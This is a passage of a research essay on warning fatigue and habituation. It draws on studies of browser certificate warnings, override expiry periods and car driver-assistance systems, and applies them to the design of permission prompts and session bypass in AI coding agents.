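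To test for fatigue, Vance and colleagues showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. These participants responded about as quickly after 14 notifications as after none, which suggests that fatigue did not cause the change. The researchers acknowledge that participants may still have become absorbed in the sorting task or better at clicking through it.

The contrast between similar and dissimilar messages is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. The messages differed in what they asked for as well as in appearance, and a request to save a program made little sense during a picture-sorting task. Few people agreed to it, so a modest increase would have been hard to detect with 60 participants per group. Reaction times also fell for the save request, from about 4.5 to 4.0 seconds (p = 0.02), but they fell more for the location request, from about 4.2 to 3.1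 seconds.

A later, longer article by the same group, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which habituation spread from notifications to warnings. Making the warning look different, or making people respond to it differently, reduced the spread. According to the article, the spread may occur even in people who can consciously tell the two apart, so teaching users the difference might not be enough.

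These results suggest that users of an AI agent may pay less attention to dangerous prompts that share a design with routine ones, as the prompts for `rm -rf old-build` and `npm test` do. These two prompts resemble each other even more than the score notification resembled the location request. If habituation spreads from routine prompts to deletion prompts, the developer will pay less attention to deletion prompts even though she has seen very few of them.

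The maker could show fewer routine prompts or give dangerous ones a separate design. A separate design works only if the software can recognise the danger beforehand. A Python script that deletes a folder would probably still appear in a routine prompt, and a developer who had learned to look for the special design might read that prompt even less carefully. If the maker used the special design too often, it would become routine too.

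### Making users engage with the text

Another approach is to keep the warning's appearance but make people do something with the important words before they can proceed. The best-known tests come from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid people recruited online to evaluate three games on different websites. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which displayed what looked like an operating system prompt to install Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in. Some participants saw the publisher's name spelled "Miicr0s0ft".

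The researchers built five designs that held the user back for a moment:

- Typing required the user to retype the publisher's name, with pasting disabled.
- Swiping required her to move the mouse across the name.
- A gradual reveal hid the name and brought it back letter by letter over four seconds.
- A moving highlight travelled from the install button to the name.
- A small pop-up asked her to look at the name and click "OK".

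Each took effect only when the user moved the mouse to the risky button. The user could refuse or close the window at any time without delay, so only the risky choice took extra effort.

The better designs cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half. In a second experiment, the game asked for access to every file on the computer. The effects were similar in size, but the samples were smaller.

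These participants saw only one such window each. In a third experiment, the researchers showed people the same window many times, with the design drawing attention to a field that contained nothing useful. Then the field changed to show information they needed to choose correctly. Even after the repetition, people with the better designs were two to three times as likely to notice the change the first time it appeared as people with an ordinary window.

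That is encouraging, but the starting rate was low. Vance and colleagues cite this experiment as finding that only 14% of users noticed the change at once. If that figure describes the ordinary window, 28% to 42% noticed with the better designs, and most people still missed it. The comparison also can't show how much attention each design had lost, because every group had gone through the repetitions.

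A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), tested four levels of exposure to the window before the change. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, more frequent exposure cut the share of people who noticed it at once to about a third. This is some of the most direct evidence that repetition itself makes people miss new text in a familiar box.

Vance and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón that tested a warning with shuffled button positions. In risky situations, people ignored it less often than a conventional warning. Vance and colleagues list this as evidence about habituation, but it also points to habit, because shuffled buttons would trip up a user who clicks in the usual place before looking.

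In the third experiment of 2013, participants knew that the windows were part of the study and that nothing of their own was at risk. Such low stakes can change the results. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite an earlier banking experiment in which two-thirds of participants playing a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with a third of those using their own passwords. Artificial tasks may therefore exaggerate how many people overlook a real threat, even if the ranking of the designs is correct.

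Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected users to find typing annoying and suggested keeping it for cases where a mistake would be especially severe. An agent could ask the developer to type `old-build` before it deletes the folder, which would take her a few seconds. If it made her type something before every test run, she would have a good reason to switch the prompts off. Typing the name guarantees that she has seen it, but after enough repetitions she might copy the letters without thinking about what is in the folder.

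### Prompts that interrupt other work

People can also overlook a warning the first time they see it if they are busy when it appears. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) examined security messages that interrupt another task. Even simple tasks interfere with each other when done together, an effect called dual-task interference. The brain-imaging part of the study had 24 participants. Their neural activity was substantially lower when a message interrupted a task than when they dealt with the message by itself, according to a summary on the news site Slashdot.

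Security Magazine reports that 74% of participants ignored a message that appeared as they went to close a web page. In the worst case the figure was 87%, according to Sophos' *Why people ignore security alerts up to 87% of the time* (2016). The researchers then worked with Google Chrome engineers to find better times to show such messages.

These rates are high enough to complicate other studies of repeated prompts. If a developer's prompts start appearing while she is answering email, her approvals will become more careless even if she hasn't habituated. An experiment on habituation therefore has to keep the timing of prompts constant or record what the user was doing when each one appeared.

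Some messages are easier to time well than others. Sophos separates alerts that need immediate attention, such as a browser's certificate warning, from those that can wait, such as notices about updates and backups. An agent's permission prompt falls somewhere between the two, because a late answer does no damage but holds up the work.

An agent is also likely to ask at a bad moment, because people often do something else while it runs. When the developer's agent asks to delete `old-build`, she may be halfway through writing a message to a colleague. If the prompt takes over her screen, the quickest way to return to her message is to press "Yes". The agent could instead show a small sign that it is waiting and ask her when she returns to the terminal.

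## Field studies of browser warnings: extra steps, wording and design

Artificial tasks may exaggerate how often people ignore warnings, so field studies are a useful check. Browser makers can record how people respond to real warnings on their own computers and show randomly chosen users a different design. Their studies cover tens of millions of decisions, and most concern certificate warnings.

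Browsers show these warnings when they can't verify a website's identity, and most are false alarms. The browser usually can't distinguish an attacker intercepting traffic on the network from a badly configured server or a Wi-Fi log-in page.

### 25 million real warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed usage data on 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly from May and June 2013. It covered certificate warnings and warnings about phishing sites and malware sites, which can infect a computer. The table gives the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users proceeded past.

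| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings of every kind except Chrome's certificate warning, although many security researchers believed at the time that users ignore nearly all warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found click-through rates of 55% to 80% for similar Firefox certificate warnings. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said afterwards that they had proceeded because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

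The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable in the table because it comes from about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing early versions of the browser, whereas Chrome's comes from 16.7 million. All the data come from people who let their browser share usage statistics, and they may be less cautious than others.

Technically skilled people may override warnings more often. Linux users proceeded past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. People running Chrome's most experimental version proceeded past 54.8% of malware warnings. However, Akhawe and Felt did not measure anyone's skill, and the pattern was not consistent, since Linux users heeded Chrome's malware warnings more often than Windows users did. If skill makes people more likely to override warnings, the effect would be particularly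 relevant to coding agents, because many of their users are programmers.

### Quick decisions and common errors

Of the people who proceeded past a Chrome certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Akhawe and Felt infer that people often give the warning less thought when they proceed. Some of them may have recognised the warning, because Chrome at that time repeated it on every visit to the same site.

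The most common certificate error was also the one people overrode most. It occurs when a certificate doesn't come from an authority the browser recognises. This error accounted for 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users proceeded past 81.8% of them. Warnings about expired certificates were less than a third as common, and users proceeded past 57.4% of those. The median time users took to respond was about 1.7 seconds for the most common warning and 2.7 seconds for the expired-certificate warning.

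Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue, but it is weak evidence that repetition wears out people's attention. They compared three types of error and did not follow individual users from one warning to the next. Regular visitors to a site with an unrecognised certificate expect the error because the site has always shown it, whereas an expired certificate surprises people who have used the site without a warning before. The timings also combine people who proceeded with people who left. Since those who proceed are quicker, the type of error with more click-throughs would have shorter times even without fatigue.

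The same figures show that some users do take in what a warning is about, since they treated the errors so differently. In 21.3% of cases where Firefox users opened the final dialog, they unticked a box that would have made their exception permanent. But Chrome users rarely sought more information, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings.

### Why comparing browsers does not isolate friction

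Getting past a certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. Firefox users clicked through much less often, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks were the cause. Chrome users also proceeded more often past malware and phishing warnings, even though those took two clicks in Chrome and only one in Firefox. And about 85% of people who reached Firefox's last certificate dialog continued.

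The browsers also differed in several other ways. Chrome did not let users proceed to some sites that hold sensitive data, such as PayPal, and the click-through rate leaves those warnings out. Warnings that users could not bypass made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's. If Chrome users would have heeded all of them, this difference alone could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, so a person who visited the same site with a faulty certificate every day counted once in Firefox and daily in Chrome. The two warnings looked different, and the browsers may have attracted different kinds of people.

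### Firefox's warning inside Chrome

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) put a copy of Firefox's certificate warning into Chrome to hold most of these differences constant. Over ten days in August 2013, they randomly assigned Chrome users to the normal warning or one of six experimental ones and recorded 130,754 warnings.

| Warning shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
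| :--- | :--- |
| Chrome's usual warning | 67.9% |
| The same, with a picture of a policeman | 68.9% |
| The same, with a picture of a criminal | 66.5% |
| The same, with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| The copy without its human figure | 55.9% |
| The copy in Google's colours and button style | 55.8% |

Showing Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning page lowered the click-through rate by about 12 points, a third of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The copy lacked Firefox's final dialog because Chrome could not yet remember exceptions. Felt and colleagues estimate that the dialog would have turned back another 15% of those still proceeding, or 8 points, if Chrome users reacted to it as Firefox users did. Design would then explain 12 to 20 points of the gap, and the rest must come from something else, such as who uses each browser.

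No single feature the researchers tested explains the 12-point difference. They had expected pictures of people watching to make users more careful, but the policeman didn't help and the criminal lowered the rate by only 1.4 points. Removing the human figure from the Firefox page had almost no effect, and neither did using Google's styling. The researchers suspect that the text, the layout or the choice of default button explains the difference.

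The extra step also seemed to do little. Users of the Firefox copy had to click "I Understand the Risks" and then a second button, and 98% of those who made the first click made the second. The second step stopped about 1 in 100 of the people who saw the warning. But the second button was hidden until the first click, so the 98% figure doesn't count anyone who looked for a way through, saw none and left. The trial can't show how many people did this, because no group saw the Firefox page with its proceed button visible from the start.

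About 15% of users turned back at Firefox's final dialog, perhaps because it gave them new technical information and required another decision. Felt and colleagues suggest that the effect of a step depends on its complexity. A plain "Are you sure?" gives users no reason to reconsider a decision they have already made.

An extra click can matter more when people care little about the choice. For *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) used a browser extension to vary the cookie notices people saw as they browsed. Hiding some options behind an extra click was the most effective of the manipulative designs they tested. An extra click won't stop someone determined to reach a website, but people who just want a notice to go away tend to take whichever answer is in front of them. A developer approving her fortieth test run is probably more like the people dismissing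 a notice.

The click-through rate stayed steady over the experiment's ten days, and it didn't change among people who saw the warning more than once. This is only a little evidence about the effect of repetition, because the warnings were occasional and the experiment was short.

### A redesign that worked without being understood

Google next tried to help people understand the certificate warning and, failing that, to steer them to safety. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) replaced a paragraph about certificates and operating systems with a single sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. The warning's new title was "Your connection is not private". The text's reading level fell from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade on a standard readability formula.

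The researchers collected 7,537 answers to short online surveys about this text and the warnings of four existing browsers. One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text. The question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Another question asked what a hacker might see if the warning appeared on Bank of America's website. With either text, 18% picked bank statements, while most thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

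Under every version of the warning, people understood fairly well that the risk depends on the site. They rated an attack as more likely when the warning appeared during online banking than on a film site, which is sensible because a bank is less likely to have misconfigured its site.

In a randomised experiment on early versions of Chrome, the new warning still had a large effect on adherence, the share of warnings that users heed.

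| Text | Visual design | Adherence |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording raised adherence by about 1 percentage point and the new design by another 26. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Other changes around the time of the release could have contributed to this increase, but it is close to the one in the experiment.

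The old warning made the options to leave and to proceed equally prominent. In the new one, the button for leaving the site is bright blue, the colour Google uses for the main action in its other products. The way to proceed is a grey text link that appears only after the user clicks "Advanced". A person who habitually presses the prominent button without reading therefore leaves the site, while someone with a firm reason to continue can still find the link. Felt and colleagues, who call this approach "opinionated design", think that hiding the link also means proceeding takes undecided users more effort, and suggests to them that the browser does not recommend it.

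They attribute the improvement to visual cues, but the redesign changed the colours and added a click at the same time. The experiment had no version with a blue button and a visible link, so it is unknown how much of the 26 points came from hiding the link. The 98% figure in the 2014 trial could not measure this effect either.

A warning design that steers people away from a site without helping them understand the risk also steers them away when the warning is a false alarm. In signal detection terms, the redesign made people more likely to leave, with no sign that it made them better at telling an attack from an expired certificate. The researchers could not check this because they did not know which warnings came from real attacks. Google accepted this drawback because leaving a site is usually a minor inconvenience and because fewer click-throughs put pressure on site owners to fix their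 certificates.

Some people may also have left because they thought they had no choice, and others may have switched to another browser. Felt and colleagues watched Chrome's help forum for complaints from people who couldn't find the link and saw none. That is a weak check, since someone who has switched browsers has little reason to complain.

### Familiar sites and users' own reasons

Chrome's malware warnings were almost always correct, so users had little reason to dismiss them as false alarms. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014) examined whether people disbelieved warnings about sites they knew. Across 3.9 million warnings over four weeks, users proceeded 25.4% of the time if the site was in their browsing history and 13.1% if it was new to them.

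The researchers also surveyed 1,397 people online about imaginary warnings. Many said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They didn't seem to realise that attackers can break into a reputable site and use it to spread malware for a few days. Learned trust is misplaced here, because years of safe visits are weak evidence about a site that someone has just taken over. The field data alone can't prove that trust was the cause, because people may also be more eager to reach familiar sites.

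Familiarity with a site doesn't fully explain click-through rates either. For sites that users had visited before, the daily rate ranged from 15.6% to 54.3%, for reasons the researchers could not identify. News coverage may be one influence. In February 2013, an attack on an advertising network set off malware warnings on YouTube and ABC News. The press told people to heed the warnings, and the overall click-through rate fell from 15% to 8%, even though these were very familiar sites.

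Google could have brought the rate to zero by removing the option to proceed. Almuhimedi and colleagues give two reasons for keeping it. Without it, a determined user might switch off the whole protection service and stay exposed, or open the site in a browser that doesn't block it. Makers of AI agents face the same problem when they block an action outright, because the user may start a session with the protections bypassed or run the command herself.

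In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, at the moment a real warning appeared, why they heeded or ignored it. Users gave many reasons, which varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. The researchers concluded that further progress would mean correcting a range of smaller misunderstandings.

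This is the most direct field evidence against blaming habituation for most browser overrides, but it is less decisive than it sounds because people can report only the reasons they know about. When surveyed, a user who clicked before taking in the warning may give a sensible reason that played no part in the click. Browser warnings are also rare enough that many users may never have habituated to them.

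### Dialogs that look like licence agreements

Even a rare dialog can resemble one that people see all the time. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests and buttons that made the decision look voluntary reduced consent, although the researchers had expected polite wording to increase it, as it does in social psychology experiments.

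Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that people had learned to click "accept" on the licence agreements that came with most software. The more the dialog looked like one of those agreements, the more blindly people accepted it. They think that politeness had a small positive effect, but that unusual wording had a larger effect by making people stop and decide. They used response times and visits to the help page as signs of whether someone had thought about the answer.

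The result is consistent with Vance and colleagues' finding that habituation can spread from routine notifications to similar-looking warnings. It is also consistent with a learned habit of clicking "accept", and consent rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, new users of an AI agent may find even their first permission prompt familiar after years of cookie notices, licence terms and app permissions.

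### Chrome now asks before insecure connections

In October 2026 Chrome began asking almost all users for permission before opening a public website over HTTP, the older web protocol, which doesn't encrypt traffic. Google took unusual care to keep this warning rare. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that users often missed the previous "Not Secure" label in the address bar, which appeared only after the connection had exposed their data.

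Google did not warn all Chrome users about insecure sites earlier because too many sites still used HTTP. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of page visits in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Even then, a warning on every insecure visit would have interrupted about 1 visit in 50. Google therefore exempted private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, where an attacker would already need to be on the local network. Chrome also does not warn about insecure sites that the user visits regularly, and Google asked the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic to switch to HTTPS.

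In a trial before the launch, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early data from the full release, nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and less than 1% see three or more. These figures don't measure how many people heed the warning. Users who find it a nuisance can switch it off in Chrome's settings, as Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning* explains.

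Because regularly visited sites are exempt, a user gets no new warning if an attacker starts tampering with an insecure site she opens every day. Google accepted some of that risk to keep the warning uncommon.

Certificate warnings could become more frequent for a while. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting one type of certificate authority key, ECDSA P-256, as part of a move to encryption that resists quantum computers. Any site that still depends on such a key will trigger a full-page warning. If many site owners miss the deadline, users will see more of the false alarms on legitimate sites that made certificate warnings easy to dismiss.

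### From browser warnings to permission prompts

Browser warnings differ from agents' permission prompts most in how often people see them. When Google redesigned its certificate warning, most Chrome users saw at most one a month. At one a month, a user would take about four years to see 50 warnings, while a developer might get 50 prompts from her agent in a day. Adherence to the redesigned warning held up for more than four months, but a typical user would have seen it only about four times, so the result is little evidence of whether a better-designed prompt would still work in the developer's second hour.

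Users also have more reason to approve an agent's permission prompt than to click through a browser warning. The prompt holds up work they asked the agent to do, whereas a user who is warned about a web page can often get what she wants somewhere else.

For the same reason, agent makers can't simply copy the blue button. Google could steer people towards leaving the site because it wanted them to heed every certificate warning, but an agent's maker wants users to approve most prompts, since most actions are harmless. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and a redesign makes users refuse 27 percentage points more often, whatever the action. Over 1,000 prompts, users would stop about 270 more harmless actions and be 27 percentage points more likely to stop the dangerous one, but many would switch the prompts off long before then.

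Favouring refusal makes more sense for a small group of actions that the software can recognise as risky, such as deleting files that existed before the session. For these, the agent could make "No" the prominent answer and put approval one step further away. The browser trials suggest that this would mainly affect people who are undecided or not reading. They give little reason to expect much from a second "Yes" button, unless the extra step shows the user something new, such as a list of the files the agent is about to delete.

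Better wording alone may also have little effect, since Chrome's clearer text barely changed what people did. But a certificate warning concerns a possible attacker on the network, whom the user cannot see. A permission prompt can name the command and the folder, which a developer can often judge for herself, so clear text could help her more than it helped Chrome's users if she reads it.

Chrome's method of keeping warnings rare is easier to apply to AI agents. Google reduced the number of harmless cases and exempted low-risk ones before it began to interrupt people. Codex's `on-request` policy already works in much the same way, since it prompts users only about actions outside the sandbox.

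## How long an override lasts in browsers and cars

How often a warning appears depends partly on how long the software remembers the user's last answer. Suppose someone proceeds past a certificate warning on Monday and opens the same site on Tuesday. If the site merely has an expired certificate, a second warning is another false alarm and gives her less reason to heed the next one. But if an attacker is intercepting her traffic, a browser that never warns her again leaves her exposed for as long as the attack lasts. Remembering her answer for longer therefore reduces false alarms but can prolong her exposure to an attack.

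### Chrome's experiment with six expiry periods

Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, studied this trade-off at Google. They tested eight browsers and found four policies.

| After the user proceeds past a certificate warning | Browsers |
| :--- | :--- |
| The browser remembers until it restarts | Chrome and Edge on Windows, Safari on Mac, UC Browser on Android |
| It remembers permanently | Safari and UC Browser on iOS |
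| The user chooses between the two, with permanent as the default | Firefox |
| The user cannot proceed at all | UC Mini on Android |

Chrome's engineers had chosen their policy largely because it was easy to program, and Weinberger and Felt guess that other companies chose theirs for the same reason. The policy also made it hard to predict how long an override would last, because a Chrome session could last anywhere from five minutes to a month, though the average was slightly less than a day.

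The researchers then randomly assigned Chrome users to one of six policies. Chrome remembered an exception either until it restarted or for a fixed period, from one day to three months. They discarded the first three months of data so that even the longest exceptions had begun to expire, and then recorded 1,614,542 warnings over 28 days.

The researchers couldn't tell which warnings were false alarms, so they used two indirect measures. The first was adherence, or how often people heeded a warning. The second, which they called the regret rate, was how often people who had overridden a warning heeded the same warning when it came back.

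| Chrome remembers the exception for | Adherence | Regret rate |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| One browser session | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

Google wanted high adherence but would accept a regret rate at most 5 percentage points above the session policy's. One week was the longest period that met this limit. The limit was a judgement, and Weinberger and Felt say a company more tolerant of regret would probably choose three months. Chrome adopted the one-week policy in September 2015. Across 9.3 million later warnings, adherence was 71.8% and the regret rate was 18.2%.

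Chrome ends an exception early if the user clears her browsing history or if the site later presents a valid certificate. The second rule limits the damage from a temporary attack, such as one over a café's Wi-Fi, because the exception ends when she next opens the site from a safe network.

### Higher adherence without more careful users

The 19-point difference between the shortest and longest policies is nearly as large as the 25-point gain from Google's redesign of the warning. A longer expiry removes repeat warnings from the count, and people override most of those, so the difference doesn't show that people became more careful.

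If people heeded 80% of the warnings they had not overridden before, whatever the policy, the regret rates above would put overall adherence at 56% when 37% of warnings were repeats and 75% when 9% were. A drop in repeats could therefore explain the whole increase, even if nobody paid more attention. Weinberger and Felt hope that fewer false alarms will make people take the remaining warnings more seriously over time. They recorded which warnings were repeats but report adherence only for all warnings together, so we can't tell from their results whether that happened.

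The regret rate has a similar problem. Someone who visits a misconfigured site every day and always proceeds may see about 28 repeat warnings in 28 days under the session policy, but at most one under the three-month policy. Her decisions therefore lower the regret rate much more under the session policy. Some of the rise from 16% to 26% may come from counting such people less often rather than from more people changing their minds. Weinberger and Felt also warn that someone who leaves the page may have been distracted.

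### Users do not know when an override ends

A few months after the change, Weinberger and Felt surveyed 1,327 people about it. They paid 100 Chrome users to say in their own words how long Chrome would remember a decision to proceed. Most described something like a session, which was wrong by then, and their ideas of a session differed. Some thought Chrome would remember the decision only once, and others thought it would remember until they closed the window or restarted the browser.

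The other respondents answered a single multiple-choice question that interrupted their browsing, as a real warning would. 49% of Australians and 60% of Americans said they didn't know how long Chrome would remember an override. When asked how long Chrome should remember it, 58% of Australians and 51% of Americans chose the shortest option, "Once, while I'm using the website", and 8% and 18% chose "Forever". Few of the people who saw the first question answered it, so these figures are rough.

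Weinberger and Felt were reassured, because users without firm expectations are unlikely to be unpleasantly surprised. But while a user who wrongly believes that her override still applies finds out at the next warning, one who wrongly believes that it has expired sees no warning and may not notice her mistake. Claude Code makes the second mistake easy, because some of its permissions end with the session and others never expire.

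### Speed warnings that return at every start

Some protections in cars come back much sooner after an override than Chrome's do. Intelligent speed assistance finds the speed limit with a camera, a digital map or both, and warns the driver or holds the car back when it exceeds the limit. EU law has required it in nearly all new cars since July 2024, according to *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

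The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires that drivers be able to switch off intelligent speed assistance, but the system turns back on each time the car starts. Manufacturers may delay this until someone has opened the driver's door, so a quick restart in traffic need not turn it back on. A light stays on while the whole system is off. Switching the system back on must not take more actions than switching it off. The rules on driver controls set no minimum number of steps for switching it off, although the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had asked for a sequence of actions.

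The regulation also requires manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance with the system off. National authorities had to send combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years from July 2024. These records are better evidence than surveys, which depend on what drivers remember and admit.

The surveys suggest that many drivers override these systems even though the systems turn back on. Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports a January 2025 survey of 1,561 car owners in the UK, where most cars use software designed to work under EU rules too. Of those with speed assistance, 46% switched it off at least some of the time, most of them because they felt they didn't need it. The figure was 42% for lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back into its lane.

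Other surveys find that drivers often switch off lane keeping. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems* (2025), based on almost 13,500 responses from across Europe, found that 30.7% of drivers do so. Only 12.8% switch off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead and which drivers trust more. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 500 truck drivers in Germany, 56% of whom switched lane keeping off.

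These percentages count people, so a driver who switches the system off on every trip counts the same as one who did it once on a narrow country road. The system turns itself back on for the next trip, which helps the second driver a great deal because she doesn't have to remember to do it.

A system that turns back on each time the car starts may do little to make a driver reconsider switching it off. At two trips a day, she switches it off about 700 times a year, always in the same seat and just after starting the car. Those are good conditions for forming a habit, so she may stop considering whether today's trip is different.

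### Lane systems that stay off

Many American cars keep the driver's last setting. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, checked whether lane maintenance systems were on in cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that the system was on in 51% of 983 vehicles in 2016. The share was 54% for systems with warnings drivers could feel, such as a vibrating seat or steering wheel, and 46% for those with audible warnings.

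In *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) report that 87% of 2,384 vehicles observed in 2023 had the lane departure system at least partly on, though the share varied widely by manufacturer.

| Maker | Vehicles | Main alert besides a visual one | Lane system on |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Mazda | 718 | Driver chooses vibration or sound | 99% |
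| Volvo | 724 | Vibration | 93% |
| Ford | 325 | Vibration | 78% |
| Honda | 374 | Vibration, then sound | 75% |
| Hyundai | 202 | Sound | 63% |
| Kia | 41 | Sound | 56% |

The rise from 51% to 87% overstates the change in drivers' behaviour, because Mazda and Volvo supplied 60% of the second sample. A simple average of the six makers' rates is 77%. The systems had also improved, as nearly all of those in the second sample could steer or brake the car back into its lane, compared with 44% in the first. The two makers that relied on sound had the lowest rates, which fits earlier surveys in which drivers called audible lane alerts annoying.

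How drivers switch the system off also seems to matter. It was on in 93% of vehicles with the control in a settings menu and 81% of those with a button. After adjusting for the maker, the car's age and several other factors, Cox and colleagues found that systems with a menu were 15% more likely to be on. The extra steps probably wouldn't deter a driver who wants an annoying system off for good, but they might stop one who is briefly irritated by roadworks. If the car has a button and keeps the setting, that driver could switch the system off for one stretch of roadworks and leave it off for years.

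Some evidence suggests that lasting overrides accumulate. For every additional 10,000 miles a car had travelled, its lane system was 2% less likely to be on. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, the journal article on the 2016 observations, also reported lower use in cars with higher mileage. However, in the 2023 data, older cars were slightly more likely to have the system on than newer cars with the same mileage and features. Observers saw each car only once, so they couldn't tell when its driver had changed the setting.

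Some newer Mazdas offer two ways to override the lane system, a menu setting that lasts and a button that works for one trip. With the one-trip button, drivers might not need to switch the system off permanently. None of the 254 Mazdas with this design had the system fully off in the menu, compared with 1% of the 452 Mazdas with a button whose setting lasts. That 1% leaves the one-trip design almost no room to do better, and the observers did not record how often drivers used the one-trip button.

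IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) suggests that American carmakers could make speed warnings turn back on at every start, as they do in the EU. Only 14% of the cars that could sound such a warning had the sound on. This may partly reflect factory settings, since at least one Mazda model in the sample came with its speed warning off. A protection that turns back on at every start overrides the driver's last choice, but it also corrects a poor factory setting that the driver didn't choose.

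### The seat-belt interlock

In the 1970s, American regulators tried a protection that drivers had no switch to turn off. In most new cars of the 1974 model year, the engine would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. More people wore belts in these cars than in earlier models. But the sensors could mistake a bag of groceries or a dog for an unbelted passenger, and many owners disabled the system, for instance by disconnecting the wiring.

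In October 1974 the backlash against the interlock led Congress to bar regulators from requiring it. The same law weakened a milder protection by stopping them from requiring a seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key.

The seat-belt interlock gave drivers no approved way to move a car unbelted, even across a car park. A driver who disconnected the wiring to do so lost the interlock on every later trip, including those on which she would have accepted it. An off switch that reset at the next start would have deliberately allowed more unbelted trips, but it would have given her less reason to disable the system permanently.

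### Ten agent sessions a week

The same choice arises with session bypass in an AI agent. A developer who starts ten two-hour sessions a week may want bypass in all of them, perhaps because she works in a disposable container, or in only one, for a tedious job on Monday morning.

| When bypass ends | Overrides if she always wants it | Unwanted hours in bypass if she wanted it once |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
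| At the end of each session | 10 a week | 0 |
| After a week | 1 a week | 18 |
| Never | None after the first | 18 in the first week, then 20 a week until she changes it back |

Suppose that an override takes ten seconds and that the two kinds of user are equally common. With session expiry instead of weekly expiry, the user who always wants bypass makes nine more overrides a week, which takes 90 seconds. The other user spends 18 fewer hours a week in bypass. The two policies are equally good if each of those hours would have lost her five seconds on average, after subtracting the time she saves by not answering prompts. One accident that destroys ten hours of work in every 7,200 hours of bypass would cause that much loss. At 20 hours a week, 7,200 hours is about seven years of work, so session expiry is the better choice unless accidents are very rare or nearly everyone who chooses bypass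 wants it every time. Records of how many sessions begin in bypass can help show how common each kind of user is.

This calculation assumes that the first user keeps typing the override. She could instead save a shortcut that adds the bypass flag whenever she launches the agent. Session expiry would then give her no protection, even on a project where she would have wanted prompts, much as disconnecting the interlock removed it from every trip. If weekly expiry is convenient enough that she never makes the shortcut, it protects her better than session expiry.

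A maker could avoid part of this conflict by ending the override when the reason for it ends. Bypass could last indefinitely inside one disposable container and end when the developer opens another project. Chrome similarly removes an exception after the site presents a valid certificate. A sign that stays visible while bypass is on, like the light in European cars, would help users who don't know how long their choice lasts.

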